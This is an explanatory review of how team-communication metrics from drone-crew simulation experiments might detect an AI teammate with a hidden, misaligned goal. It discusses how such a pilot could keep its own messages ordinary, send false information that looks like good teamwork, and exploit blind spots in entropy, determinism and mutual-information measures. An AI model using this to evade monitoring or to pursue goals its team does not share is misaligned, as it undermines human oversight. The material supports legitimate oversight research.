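# Detecting a misbehaving AI teammate from patterns of team communication

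## Why might team communication reveal a misbehaving AI?

Human factors is the study of how people work with machines and with one another. Since the late 1990s, researchers in this field have measured how a team thinks by analysing who sends messages to whom, when, and in what order. Many of their experiments use simulated drone missions, and in some of these a computer program, or a person posing as one, flies the drone. The researchers wanted to know how well teams coordinate, but their measurements might also help with the newer problem of noticing when an AI teammate is pursuing a goal the rest of the team does not share.

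In a drone crew, for example, a human navigator plans the route, a human photographer operates the camera, and an AI pilot flies the aircraft. The navigator tells the pilot which target comes next, and the pilot acknowledges the message but steers for a place nobody asked for. The pilot's own messages may look ordinary. But the photographer does not see the expected target, and the navigator sees the heading drift from the plan, so one of them writes to ask what is going on. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016), a report on experiments with such crews, gives an example of the messages its observers counted: "Are we headed to the next target? We appear to be off course." Its coding scheme also has a category that covers arguments over "conflicting goals or incorrect destination".

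Part of the evidence in this example comes from the two humans. An AI pilot that is hiding something can choose its own words, but it has less control over what its teammates write once the drone turns the wrong way. A monitoring program could count their questions and time their replies without access to the pilot's internal workings.

### Team cognition

Team cognition is the perceiving, deciding and coordinating that a team does as a unit. In an older account, it happens in the members' heads, and a team thinks well when its members have the same, or at least compatible, knowledge about the task and each other. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021), a review of research on teams of people and machines, describes these "shared mental models" as a common framework for interpreting events and cites research in which teams that had them performed better.

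Researchers measure a team's shared knowledge by questioning its members one at a time. In one experiment, Cooke and her co-authors took terms from the task, such as altitude, target and shutter speed, and asked each participant to rate how closely pairs of them were related. Software turned each person's ratings into a network of linked terms. A crew's similarity score was the proportion of links that two members shared, averaged over the crew's three pairs of members.

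The rival theory, interactive team cognition, holds that a team's thinking happens in the exchanges between its members. Cooke (2015) sets out the theory's three claims in *Team Cognition as Interaction*. First, team cognition is an activity, so two crews with identical knowledge can differ in it if one of them passes on the altitude too late. Second, researchers have to measure it at the level of the team, because no individual's answers contain the order and timing of the exchanges. Third, it depends on context. Ten questions in two minutes may be healthy when a new target has just appeared and a bad sign on a quiet stretch of the route. This makes a detector harder to build, because no single pattern counts as normal.

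The experiment with the rating task, in which 20 all-human crews flew five missions each, gives some support to the interactive view. The crews' scores and observers' ratings of their coordination both improved with practice, and crews rated as better coordinated tended to score higher. The similarity of crew members' knowledge did not change reliably between the first mission and the last. This evidence is only suggestive, because Cooke and colleagues had to discard some of the rating pairs due to an error in the list of terms, and the similarity measure may have been too insensitive to detect a change in 20 crews.

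Even if team cognition consists in interaction, not all interaction is necessarily cognition. In *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of 51 publications, Josten (2026) accepts messages as evidence of team cognition only if they carry content that matters to the task, another member takes that content up, and the exchange contributes to a change in what the team understands, plans or coordinates. The number of messages alone doesn't show whether these conditions are met. Among the 20 crews, those that sent more messages did slightly worse, if anything, though the correlation (−0.34) is too weak to rely on with so few crews.

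Methods differ in how close they come to Josten's standard. *Teamwork and Communication Methods and Metrics for Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Baker, Schaefer and Hill, 2019), a survey for the US Army, covers several, including human coders who classify each message, computer analysis of language, maps of who contacts whom, and voice analysis. Communication flow is the barest kind of data, recording only each message's sender, receiver and time. A chat program can log it automatically, which makes it attractive for monitoring, but it leaves out the content that Josten asks for.

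### The simulated drone task

Most of the relevant experiments use the same simulator, developed by Nancy Cooke's laboratory in Arizona and modelled on the ground control station of the US Air Force's Predator drone. Three people, or two people and an AI, fly reconnaissance missions of up to 40 minutes and try to photograph as many targets as they can. An ordinary mission has 11 or 12 targets and a demanding one about 20. A crew typically flies five missions in a day. It starts each mission with 1,000 points and loses points for things like missed targets and time spent with an alarm on. The rate of good photographs counts most toward the score.

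Each of the three roles has information that the others lack. The navigator makes the flight plan and knows the speed and altitude limits at each point on the route. The pilot controls heading, altitude and airspeed. The photographer sets the camera and knows what conditions each picture needs. All three can see the drone's current heading, speed and altitude, and in the experiments with AI pilots they share their other information by text chat. The software records each message's sender and recipient, and when it was sent and opened.

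A good photograph requires three exchanges in a fixed order, which the researchers call information, negotiation and feedback. First the navigator tells the pilot about the next target and its restrictions. Then the pilot and the photographer agree on an altitude and airspeed that suit the camera; a typical request from the photographer is "Raise altitude above 3000 for H-area." Finally the photographer tells the other two whether the picture is good, and the crew moves on. Crews can go through this sequence in many different rhythms because the timing isn't fixed.

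Crew members exchange information by pushing it (giving it unasked) or pulling it (asking for it). Crews that work well tend to push more and pull less as they gain experience, because each member learns what the others will need.

The task suits this detection method because nobody can take a photograph alone, so a pilot that flies to the wrong place interferes with both of its teammates within minutes. An AI agent whose colleagues seldom depend on its work could go wrong for much longer before anyone had a reason to send a message.

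### The synthetic teammate

A synthetic teammate is a software agent that fills a full role in a team. The original one, built at the Air Force Research Laboratory, acted as the pilot in the drone task. Its builders used ACT-R, a framework for simulating human memory, attention and action in fine detail, including delays and forgetting. It ran on about 2,400 if-then rules, with a vocabulary of 58,000 words, rather than on a language model as today's AI agents do. According to *Maintaining Team Training Efficacy with Autonomous Synthetic Teammates* (Myers et al., 2016), it took more than a decade and millions of dollars to develop.

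The program had six goals: to set the airspeed, altitude, course and next waypoint, and to send and receive messages. It used the same controls as a human pilot. To choose a destination, it stepped through an alphabetical list of 109 waypoints, comparing letters to decide whether to go forwards or backwards, much as a person would. It could read chat messages, keep track of the flight, ask for information it lacked, and treat a teammate's question as requiring an answer.

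The AI teammate picked its messages from templates with one or two blanks to fill in. It could not understand the full range of ordinary English, so the experimenters gave the human crew members model sentences to use with it. It also could not read and fly at the same time, because both tasks needed the same central processor.

Cooke and colleagues tested the synthetic pilot in an experiment with 30 crews. Ten crews flew with it, ten with a novice human pilot, and ten with a trained experimenter who sent and requested information at the right times. Crews with the synthetic pilot averaged 293 points and crews with a novice 249, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while the experimenter's crews averaged 398. The synthetic pilot's individual score averaged 608 with human partners, below the novices' 765, although it had reached 889 in trials with simple software partners. In four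 missions, technical faults made it stop interacting with the crew, even when their messages were clear and on time.

Crews with the synthetic pilot also exchanged fewer status updates than the all-human crews (an average of 14.9, against 19.3 with a novice pilot and 25.5 with the experimenter). The novice crews asked each other fewer questions about status as they gained experience, from 14.2 in the first mission to 7.4 in the last, whereas crews with the synthetic pilot stayed between 5 and 6 throughout. The synthetic pilot was not malicious, but a detector that treated all-human crews as normal could have raised an alarm about it. A detector would therefore need a baseline from crews that work with a sound AI.

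### Failing, hijacked and misaligned teammates

An AI pilot can fly to the wrong place for different reasons. A failing teammate shares the team's goal but makes errors or stops working, as the synthetic pilot did in those four missions. A hijacked teammate is under an outsider's control. A misaligned teammate pursues a goal of its own that the team does not share.

Researchers have studied the first two in the drone task. Lematta's thesis (2019) examined crews that faced failures of the automation and of the pilot's autonomy over ten missions. Grimm, Demir and colleagues (2018) added a malicious attack as a third kind of trouble in *The Complex Dynamics of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming*. The "AI" pilot in this research was a hidden person following a script, a setup known as a Wizard of Oz study.

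Lyons and colleagues adopt a definition of a team in which members share at least one common goal, and they treat signals of that shared intent as part of what makes a team work. A misaligned agent has a role in the team but doesn't meet this definition. The closest human case they discuss is social loafing, where someone puts in less effort than the rest of the team. A misaligned pilot, however, may put in plenty of effort and fly very well. It may also have a reason to keep its messages normal, which a pilot with a software fault does not. We therefore can't simply apply results from failing teammates to misaligned ones. A hijacked pilot is a closer comparison, because someone is deliberately steering it towards a different goal.

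A fault, an intruder and a misaligned agent may look the same at first to the navigator and the photographer, because in each case the drone is off course and the pilot's answers do not help. The remedies differ. An engineer can repair a fault and a security team can shut out an intruder, but a misaligned agent that passes every technical check will still have its goal.

### From a hidden goal to an alarm

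Detection depends on four steps, any of which can fail: the agent's different goal changes what it says or does, teammates who depend on it react, their reaction changes the pattern of communication, and the metric detects the change.

The AI pilot's goal may not change anything that matters to the crew. For example, the pilot may want to pass over a site that is already on the planned route, or it may be waiting for a later mission. Until its goal conflicts with the team's, it behaves as a loyal pilot would, so the crew has nothing to notice.

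Teammates may fail to react to an AI's misbehavior. In the experiment with 20 all-human crews, Cooke and colleagues deliberately disrupted communication between crew members at set points, and the crews largely failed to notice. People expect gaps in chat. In an earlier experiment, recipients took 10.5 seconds on average to open a text message. A pilot that answers late or leaves something out can benefit from the same tolerance. People's beliefs about the pilot may also affect how they communicate. All the pilots in the 20-crew experiment were human, but the experimenters told half the crews that their pilot was synthetic. Those crews made 696 suggestions to one another, compared with 511 in the other crews. The difference is statistically weak, but if it is real, people's expectations can change how a team communicates even when the pilot's goal stays the same.

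A reaction may also leave the communication pattern unchanged. If the navigator sends the pilot a worried question instead of the usual next waypoint, the sender, receiver and time stay the same, so a record of communication flow shows no difference. Crews also adapt, and once they settle into a workaround, it becomes part of their normal pattern. Myers and colleagues suspect that some crews changed how they worked to make up for the synthetic pilot's weaknesses.

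The metric may also miss a change that did occur. The 20 crews sent roughly 100 messages per mission, so five messages about a wrong heading would be about 5 percent of the total, and a metric calculated over the whole 40 minutes could easily overlook them. Some metrics therefore use short, moving windows of time, but these react more to ordinary events, because a new target or a broken display can prompt the same burst of questions as a disloyal pilot.

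A detector's sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of misbehaviour cases that it flags. Its false positive rate is the share of normal cases that it wrongly flags. The base rate is the share of all monitored cases that involve misbehaviour. The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct, and it depends on the other three. If misaligned pilots are rare enough, most alarms will be false even when the detector rarely flags a normal crew.

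## How are the communication metrics calculated?

To calculate a metric from a drone crew's chat log, an analyst keeps some of the log's columns, such as the sender and the time, divides the mission into steps, and counts something in each step. A detector's accuracy depends first on what it counts, because a change that shows up only in a discarded column can't affect the metric.

Most of the metrics below use communication flow and discard the text. Wiltshire, Hudson and colleagues give the practical reason in *Social Analytics of Team Interaction using Dynamic Complexity Heat Maps* (2020). Methods that analyse meaning took more time and computing power, so they were hard to use with larger teams or in near real time.

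### Determinism

Determinism (DET) measures how much a crew repeats sequences of communication. It comes from recurrence analysis, which finds when a system returns to an earlier state. Researchers use a "joint" version for drone crews because it follows all three members at once.

The analyst first turns the log into ones and zeros. In *Exploration of Teammate Trust and Interaction Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Demir, McNeese and colleagues, 2021), each member gets a 1 for every minute in which they send at least one message and a 0 for every other minute. A 40-minute mission becomes three rows of 40 digits, one row per member. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2019) chose the one-minute interval by lengthening the interval one second at a time until DET stopped rising.

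Here are six minutes from an imaginary crew with a very regular rhythm:

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pilot | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Photographer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In minute 1 the navigator and the pilot discuss the next target. In minute 2 the pilot and the photographer agree on an altitude, and in minute 3 the photographer reports on the picture. The crew then does the same for another target.

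Next, the analyst compares every minute with every later minute and marks the pair if each of the three members has the same digit in both minutes. In this record, minute 1 matches minute 4, minute 2 matches minute 5, and minute 3 matches minute 6. On a grid with the minutes along both edges, these three marks form a diagonal line. A diagonal line represents a sequence that the crew repeated, and the line's length is the number of marks on it.

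DET is the share of all marks that lie on diagonal lines of at least some minimum length:

DET = Σ l·P(l) for l ≥ l_min, divided by Σ l·P(l) for all l

Here l is the length of a line, P(l) is the number of lines with exactly that length, and l_min is the minimum length, which the analyst chooses. An isolated mark counts as a line of length 1. The imaginary crew has one line of three marks and no isolated marks, so with a minimum of 2 its DET is 3/3, or 100 percent. *Understanding Team Cognition through Communication Analysis* (Fouse, 2012) explains that DET is zero for a record that never repeats and 100 percent for one that repeats perfectly, and that real teams fall in between.

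Now suppose the drone goes off course in minute 6. The navigator and the pilot exchange messages about it, and the photographer has no picture to report on. The last column changes to 1, 1, 0, which matches minutes 1 and 4. There are now four marks. Two (1 with 4, and 2 with 5) still form a line, and the other two (1 with 6, and 4 with 6) are isolated, so DET is 2/4, or 50 percent.

One irregular minute halves DET here only because the record is so short. In a 39-minute mission with the same three-minute rhythm, making the same change to minute 21 lowers DET from 100 to about 94 percent.

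Shared silence counts as repetition. Suppose that nobody writes for four minutes after minute 6. Each of these minutes has the digits 0, 0, 0, so they all match each other and add six marks: a line of three, a line of two and an isolated one. This raises DET from 50 to 70 percent (7/10). A crew that has gone quiet because its pilot stopped answering can therefore look more orderly than it did while its members were asking questions.

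Constant chatter has the same effect. If all three members write at least once a minute, every column is 1, 1, 1 and DET is 100 percent regardless of what they write. Even randomly timed messages produce some repetition. If each member wrote in a random half of the minutes, DET would be about 23 percent, and if each wrote in a random 80 percent of them, it would be about 53 percent. An analyst who compares a busy crew with a quiet one has to correct for this, for example by shuffling each crew's minutes and measuring how far the real DET exceeds the shuffled one. Demir, McNeese and Cooke show plots of two real crews, one that knew its pilot was human (DET of 46 percent) and one that believed its pilot was synthetic (77.6 percent).

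The coding also leaves out the recipient, the number of messages and the text, so a worried question sent in place of the next target doesn't change DET.

Other versions of recurrence analysis use the order of speakers instead of minutes. Fouse recorded five-person planning teams and added a code to the sequence each time a different person began to speak. This method merges two simultaneous conversations into a single jumbled sequence, so Fouse warns that it may not suit larger teams. *Conversation dynamics in a multiplayer video game with knowledge asymmetry* (Simpson, Nalepka and colleagues, 2022) analysed the speech of whole four-person teams and, separately, the exchanges between the drone operator and the players on the ground. Splitting the record this way can show one role's part in a pattern.

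DET doesn't identify which sequence a team repeats. For that, Fouse calculated the information in a particular pattern:

pattern information = p(pattern) × log₂[p(pattern) / product of p(code) for each speaker in it]

Suppose the navigator takes a quarter of the turns and the pilot takes half. If the order were random, "navigator, then pilot" would make up one eighth of consecutive pairs of turns. If it makes up a quarter of them, the pattern information is 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.125), or 0.25 bits. A pair that occurs as often as expected by chance has a value of zero.

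### Moving-window entropy

Entropy measures variety. Grimm, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, give each channel, such as pilot to navigator, its own symbol. They use the times at which crew members sent and opened messages to build a record with one state per second, and they leave the text out. For each 120-second window they then calculate

H = −Σ p·log₂ p

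where p is the share of the window that the crew spends in a given state, and the sum runs over all the states in the window. The result is in bits.

Suppose a crew is silent for half of a window. The channel from pilot to navigator is active for a quarter of it, and two other channels are active for an eighth each:

| State | Share of window (p) | −log₂ p | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
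| Pilot to navigator | 1/4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Navigator to photographer | 1/8 | 3 | 0.375 |
| Photographer to pilot | 1/8 | 3 | 0.375 |

The contributions add up to 1.75 bits. If the crew is silent for the whole window, silence is the only state, with a share of 1, and the entropy is zero.

The window then moves forward by one second and the program repeats the calculation, producing a curve that rises and falls through the mission. Grimm and colleagues interpret a rise as reorganization, a change in the crew's pattern of interaction. In *A Typology for the Application of Team Coordination Dynamics* (2022), Gorman and Wiltshire describe a live version of the method that keeps the window in place and passes new data through it as they arrive.

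Trouble can raise or lower entropy. If the photographer starts asking the navigator about a strange heading, and these messages take up 15 of the 60 silent seconds in the example, entropy rises from 1.75 to 2.16 bits. If both humans stop writing and wait for a pilot that doesn't reply, entropy falls towards zero. A detector that flags only spikes would miss this drop.

Unlike DET, entropy doesn't depend on order, so shuffling the 120 seconds would leave it unchanged. It also doesn't depend on which channel is which. If the pilot and the navigator swapped all their messages, the entropy would be the same, even though one of them might now be giving instructions that the other should give.

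A change in communication shows up gradually in the metrics, because thirty seconds after a new pattern begins, it fills only a quarter of a 120-second window. A shorter window would show the change sooner, but each value would be calculated from fewer messages and would fluctuate more. Neighbouring values share 119 of their 120 seconds, so the 2,281 values from a 40-minute mission provide far less independent evidence than 2,281 separate measurements would.

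### Entropy in the rest of the system

The same calculation works on data from the aircraft and its controls. In layered dynamics, Grimm and colleagues divide the drone system into layers and calculate entropy for each. The communication layer has nine sensors, which record message traffic between crew members. The vehicle layer also has nine, which cover measurements such as speed, altitude, heading and fuel. The controls layer has 21, which cover the pilot's flight controls, the photographer's camera settings and the navigator's route planning. A fourth, system-wide layer combines the other three.

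Many of these readings are continuous, so the researchers convert them into a few symbols. Speed, for example, has four symbols: speeding up, slowing down, constant, and alarm. Each second, the program joins the symbols from all the sensors in a layer into one, so a change in any sensor's symbol produces a different state.

With so many sensors, the whole system has about 275 billion possible states, by Grimm and colleagues' conservative estimate. But a 120-second window can contain at most 120 different states, which limits its entropy to log₂ 120, or about 6.9 bits. If something in the system changes every second, the system-wide entropy is already near this limit and cannot rise much when a real problem begins. The communication layer has fewer sensors and long silences, so its entropy has more room to rise.

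Layers can help locate a problem. When a pilot turns away from the planned target, the controls and the vehicle change first, and the crew's messages change only after someone notices. But the symbols describe how the aircraft is moving, not where it is supposed to go, so a drone that flies steadily to the wrong target can have the same vehicle entropy as one that flies steadily to the right one. A program that also had the flight plan could check the destination directly.

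Grimm and colleagues use the entropy curve to time a crew's response to a failure. They record how many seconds pass before entropy first becomes extreme, before it reaches its most extreme value, and before it is extreme for the last time. They defined "extreme" for these "relaxation times" based on the values between the start and end of each failure, which they could do because they knew when they made the pilot fail. Someone monitoring a real team doesn't know when a failure began, or whether there is one, so the relaxation times can't serve as an alarm in this form.

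### Novelty

A spike in entropy may be routine, because a crew may exchange a burst of messages whenever it reaches a new target. Grimm and colleagues therefore also measure novelty, or how far the entropy curve departs from the curve expected from the crew's own history.

The program takes the current entropy and searches the record for earlier moments when it was similar. It looks up what entropy was 20 seconds after each of those moments and averages the results to get a prediction. It then waits 20 seconds and calculates the error:

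novelty = √(actual entropy − predicted entropy)²

The novelty at a single moment is the size of the difference between predicted and actual entropy. Suppose entropy is now 1.75 bits and was close to that at three earlier moments. Twenty seconds after those moments, it was 1.6, 1.7 and 1.8 bits, so the prediction for twenty seconds from now is 1.7 bits. If entropy is actually 2.3 bits then, the novelty is 0.6.

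This method searches the history for similar moments, so its predictions are poor early in a mission, when there are few to find. If the pilot has worked against its crew from the first minute, its effects on the crew are part of that history and may look normal. If the pilot provokes a second burst of worried questions, that burst will seem less novel because the first is among the moments used for the prediction. The crew's first encounter with an innocent fault, however, may score very high.

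### Stability

Researchers can also describe a crew by how it responds to disruptions of its routine. Gorman, Dunbar and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding and Modeling Teams As Dynamical Systems*, use the term attractor for a pattern of behaviour that a system settles into. After a disturbance, the system returns quickly to a stable attractor but has trouble returning to an unstable one. It needs active control to stay in a metastable one.

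The largest Lyapunov exponent, written λ, expresses stability as a number. It describes what happens to a small difference between two similar moments in the crew's history:

d(t) ≈ d(0)·e^(λt)

Here d(0) is the difference at the start and d(t) is the difference after time t. If λ is negative, the difference shrinks and the crew falls back into the same pattern. If λ is positive, the difference grows and the crew's behaviour becomes hard to predict. For example, a difference of 0.1 grows to about 0.27 in 20 minutes if λ is 0.05 per minute, and shrinks to about 0.04 if λ is −0.05 per minute.

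To estimate λ, researchers first need a series of numbers that describes the crew's coordination over time. *Team coordination dynamics* (Gorman, Amazeen and Cooke, 2010) introduced one for three-person drone crews. According to Wiltshire and colleagues, it reflects whether information, negotiation and feedback occur in a particular order, no matter which member provides them. The analyst then combines each value with earlier or later values from the same series, so that the crew's history becomes a path through an abstract space. Where two parts of the path pass close to each other, the analyst measures how fast they separate or converge, and λ is the average of these rates.

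The result is one number for a long stretch of activity, and interpreting it requires assuming that the underlying pattern stays the same throughout. A pilot that turns against its crew halfway through a mission would break that assumption. Gorman and Wiltshire also think that methods relying on a fixed pattern are awkward for live use, because an analyst may have to reset the parameters as new data come in.

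Neither a high nor a low exponent is inherently good. *Team coordination and effectiveness in human autonomy teaming*, which compares crews with different kinds of pilot, assumes a nonlinear relationship between coordination dynamics and performance, so a more stable crew is not necessarily a better one. For example, a crew that has found a workaround for a bad pilot may be very stable.

### Pushing and pulling

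To tell pushing (giving information unasked) from pulling (asking for it), someone has to read the messages.

In one experiment, 22 crews flew ten missions with a scripted "AI" pilot. Two experimenters independently sorted the messages, including the pilot's, into five kinds of behaviour that count as either pushing or pulling. They divided the number of pushes and pulls by the minutes the crew spent in each situation, so that they could compare a short failure with a longer normal stretch. For instance, fourteen pushes during a seven-minute failure is a rate of two per minute.

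Two people may read the same message differently, so researchers report how well their coders agree. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed share of messages on which the coders agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 92 percent of messages and chance alone would produce 50 percent, kappa is 0.84. In the experiment with 22 crews it was 0.844 for pushing and 0.861 for pulling, which is high. The coding rules were evidently clear enough for two trained people to apply them in nearly the same way.

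These rates can show a change in one member's behaviour, such as a pilot that stops volunteering its airspeed. But sending false information also counts as a push. A hijacked pilot that keeps sending the photographer wrong altitudes therefore has a high pushing rate, which would be a sign of good teamwork in a loyal pilot. Pulls are also ambiguous, since "What is your heading?" may be a routine question or the first sign of suspicion.

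### Measures of content

Latent semantic analysis is an older way for a computer to compare the meaning of texts. It starts with a large table that shows how often each word occurs in each of many documents. A mathematical technique called singular value decomposition compresses the table to a few hundred dimensions, so that words used in similar contexts end up close together. The program gives each message a position by adding up the positions of its words, and compares two messages, a and b, by the cosine of the angle between them:

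similarity = (a·b) / (|a|·|b|)

In two dimensions, a message at (3, 4) has a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, with one at (4, 3) and zero with one at (4, −3). A monitoring program could compare a pilot's reply with the question before it, or with what pilots in good crews write at the same stage of a mission. A low score would suggest that the reply is off topic.

The method ignores word order because it adds words together. "Raise altitude, not speed" and "Raise speed, not altitude" therefore have the same position, although a pilot that confuses them will ruin the photograph.

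Other content measures count features of a conversation. Georgila, Gordon and colleagues (2025) analysed transcripts of intercom messages from US Navy training exercises to see whether such features could predict experts' ratings of the teams. They counted speakers, turns, words per turn, and dialogue acts, which are the purposes of utterances, such as asking or confirming. Some features required people to annotate the transcripts by hand.

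Language models can now do much of this work as the messages arrive. A developer can give a model the same rules the human coders used and have it label each message as a push or a pull. A model can also recognise that a reply avoids the question, or that the navigator has made the same request three times in different words. If it has access to the aircraft's instruments, it can compare the pilot's reported altitude with the real one, which would expose false pushes that raise the score in a simple count.

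This could help with a problem that Gorman and Wiltshire raise about flow metrics in general, which is that similar patterns can have different intentions behind them, just as a wink and a blink look alike. They suggest adding real-time analysis of what people say. Researchers would have to compare a model's labels with those of human coders, as the human coders did with each other, and repeat the check whenever they change the model or its instructions. Otherwise they could mistake the effect of a software update for a change in the crew. The right labels also depend on the job. *Review on unobtrusive estimation of team processes underlying team situation awareness* recommends analysing the task first, because the same measure can mean different things in different settings.

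### Tracing a change to one member

When a crew's entropy spikes, someone still has to work out which member to investigate. Researchers have used mutual information for this. It measures how much knowing one series reduces the uncertainty about another, and *Are Neurodynamic Organizations A Fundamental Property of Teamwork?* applies it to the brain signals of pairs of teammates. For two series X and Y, the formula is

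I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y)·log₂[p(x,y) / (p(x)·p(y))]

where p(x,y) is how often a value of X and a value of Y occur together, and p(x) and p(y) are how often each occurs overall.

Suppose an analyst divides part of a mission into eight intervals. The pilot sends messages in four of them, and the crew's entropy is high in four. If these are the same four, the mutual information is 1 bit, because the analyst can tell exactly when entropy is high from the pilot's activity. If three coincide, it is 0.19 bits. If only two coincide, as expected by chance, it is zero. The analyst repeats the calculation for the navigator and the photographer to see whose activity is most closely tied to the crew's entropy.

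*Measuring Real-Time Team Cognition During Team Training*, by Gorman, Grimm and colleagues (2019), applies this idea to medical teams and submarine crews in simulated emergencies. The researchers first looked for significant changes in each team's communication. They then identified who had contributed to each change using a filtering step, run after the event and guided by mutual information between members. *Bio-behavioral Team Dynamics Measurement System* describes a later tool that calculates entropy and mutual information in real time to show how influence is distributed across a team.

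The member with the highest score may not have caused the problem. In one of the medical simulations, a surgical instrument started a fire, and Gorman and Wiltshire report that the surgeon and the registered nurse drove the team's reorganization in response. In a drone crew with a misaligned pilot, the navigator could score highest because they are sending everyone urgent messages about the aircraft being off course.

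The formula contributes to this problem. Mutual information is symmetric, so it doesn't show whether the pilot influences the crew or the crew influences the pilot. It also doesn't show whether high entropy coincides with the pilot's activity or its silence. In the example with eight intervals, a pilot that is silent whenever entropy is high and active whenever it is low also scores 1 bit.

People who talk more may also score higher. In 32 three-person groups working on a programming task, researchers calculated the mutual information between each student's speech and the group's problem-solving. As they expected, the student who controlled the shared screen scored higher than the other two, but students who spoke more words also scored higher. Across groups, the controller's score had a 0.97 correlation with the average score of the other two, so a student's score depended far more on which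 group they were in than on their role in it.

An analyst can narrow the search by shifting one series by a few seconds to see whether the pilot's actions tend to come before or after the crew's messages. The separate layers help because they record what the pilot did with the controls. If the controls change first and the navigator's questions follow, it is reasonable to start by investigating the pilot. But a broken display or a false instruction from someone else can produce the same order of events, so the pilot could still be innocent.

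The table compares the metrics. "Names a member" means the result points to a particular person or agent, who may or may not be responsible.

| Metric | Input | Output | Uses content? | Names a member? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DET | A 1 or 0 per member per minute | 0 to 100 percent | No | No |
| Moving-window entropy | Message channels or sensor states, each second | Bits | No | No, but it can point to a layer |
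| Novelty | The entropy curve | Prediction error in bits | No | No |
| Largest Lyapunov exponent | A series of coordination values | Rate at which differences grow or shrink | Only to identify the type of exchange | No |
| Pushing and pulling | Messages coded by hand | Messages per minute | Yes | Yes, the sender |
| Latent semantic analysis | Message text | Similarity score | Yes, but not word order | Yes, the sender |
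| Language-model labels | Message text, plus instrument readings if available | Labels and counts | Yes | Yes, the sender or someone the message describes |
| Mutual information | One member's series and another member's or the crew's | Bits | Optional | Yes, the member most closely tied to the change |

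## What have the metrics been shown to measure?

Researchers validate a metric by comparing it with something they already know. To test whether DET predicts how well drone crews perform, they calculate it for many crews and compare it with the crews' scores. To test whether entropy reveals disturbances, they cause one at a known time and check whether entropy changes. A metric can pass one of these tests and fail the other. It may rank crews correctly at the end of a mission but change too slowly to detect a fault, or it may change sharply at every fault but be only weakly related to how many targets a crew photographs.

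Most validation studies of team communication metrics test whether they can predict performance or detect disturbances. Both uses are relevant to monitoring an AI teammate, partly because the experiments show that many things besides misbehavior change how a team communicates.

### A human pilot with a false label

The experiment with 20 all-human crews varied only whether the crew believed its pilot, who sat in a separate room, was a computer or a person at another site. Volunteers were randomly assigned to the pilot's role in both groups of ten crews, so the pilots should have been about equally good.

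Cooke and colleagues report almost equal average scores per mission, about 256 points for the misinformed crews and 259 for the control crews. Yet *The Impact of Perceived Autonomous Agents on Dynamic Team Behaviors* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2018) reports that the control crews performed better. The likely explanation is that the misinformed crews did worse on a second measure, target processing efficiency. On this measure, a crew starts with 1,000 points and loses one for every second it spends near a target, plus 200 for a bad or missed photograph. Two crews can therefore have similar mission scores even if one takes longer over each target. Demir and colleagues also found that the control crews planned more, and they link the misinformed crews' lack of planning to their weaker performance.

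The misinformed crews rated their pilot more highly as a team member than the control crews did, and were keener to work with the same pilot again. They also made more suggestions, so a monitoring program that treated a rise in suggestions as a sign of distrust would have misclassified them. It is uncertain how firmly they believed the story. Afterwards, 90 percent of their navigators and photographers said they had at some point suspected the pilot was human, although the wording of the question may have suggested the idea to them.

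The communication metrics did not clearly separate the two groups. Cooke and colleagues applied recurrence analysis to the sequence of senders and receivers in the chat logs. The overall rate of repetition was nearly the same in both groups. DET differed somewhat, but a difference at least that large would occur about 23 percent of the time even if the label had no effect. With ten crews in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. It had an 80 percent chance of detecting one only if the groups differed by about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large by the usual standards of psychology.

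The group comparison is a better guide to the typical difference in DET than the two published plots, which suggest a larger difference. The plots have DET values of 46 and 77.6 percent, but each shows a single crew, and the researchers coded these records minute by minute instead of message by message. In the group comparison, the label accounted for 7.9 percent of the variation in DET. Suppose that the misinformed crews were the more repetitive group, as the researchers concluded from later analyses, and that DET follows a bell curve within each group. Then, given one random crew from each group, choosing the one with the higher DET would identify the misinformed crew about two times in three, compared with half the time by guessing.

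Both plots show high-performing crews, including the one with the very repetitive pattern, so even an extreme DET does not reliably indicate a crew in trouble.

Cooke and colleagues also calculated a coordination score for each target:

coordination score = (F − I) / (F − N)

I is when the navigator passes on information about the target, N is when the pilot and the photographer negotiate the altitude and airspeed, and F is when the photographer gives feedback. If these happen at minutes 10, 12 and 15, the score is (15 − 10)/(15 − 12), or about 1.7. If the pilot delays the negotiation until minute 14, the score rises to 5. A score below 1 means that the negotiation began before the navigator had sent the information. This measure uses the structure of the task, so it could in principle detect a pilot that stalls the negotiation. The stability of the scores over time, measured with Lyapunov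 exponents, did not differ reliably between the two groups.

The score also depends on the medium. In an earlier experiment, Cooke and colleagues compared ten crews that spoke over an intercom with ten that used text chat. The two groups did not differ reliably in performance, but the chat crews had lower coordination scores. Their scores also followed a more persistent pattern, with a Hurst exponent of 0.95 against 0.90. (A value near 1 means that high scores tend to follow high scores, and low scores tend to follow low scores, over long periods.) The researchers warn that these differences do not mean either group coordinated better. Moving a team from radio to chat would change its metrics even if every member behaved as before.

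The simplest measure in that experiment had a clearer link with performance. When crew members opened their messages sooner, their crews tended to score higher. But the calculation appears to treat four missions by the same crew as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

### Synthetic, novice and expert pilots

The second experiment varied the type of pilot. In each of the 30 crews, the pilot was the ACT-R program, a novice or an expert (the trained experimenter). The table shows group averages, except in the last row, where the DET values come from one example crew per group.

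| | Synthetic pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Target processing efficiency | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| DET of one example crew | 52% | 34% | 47% |

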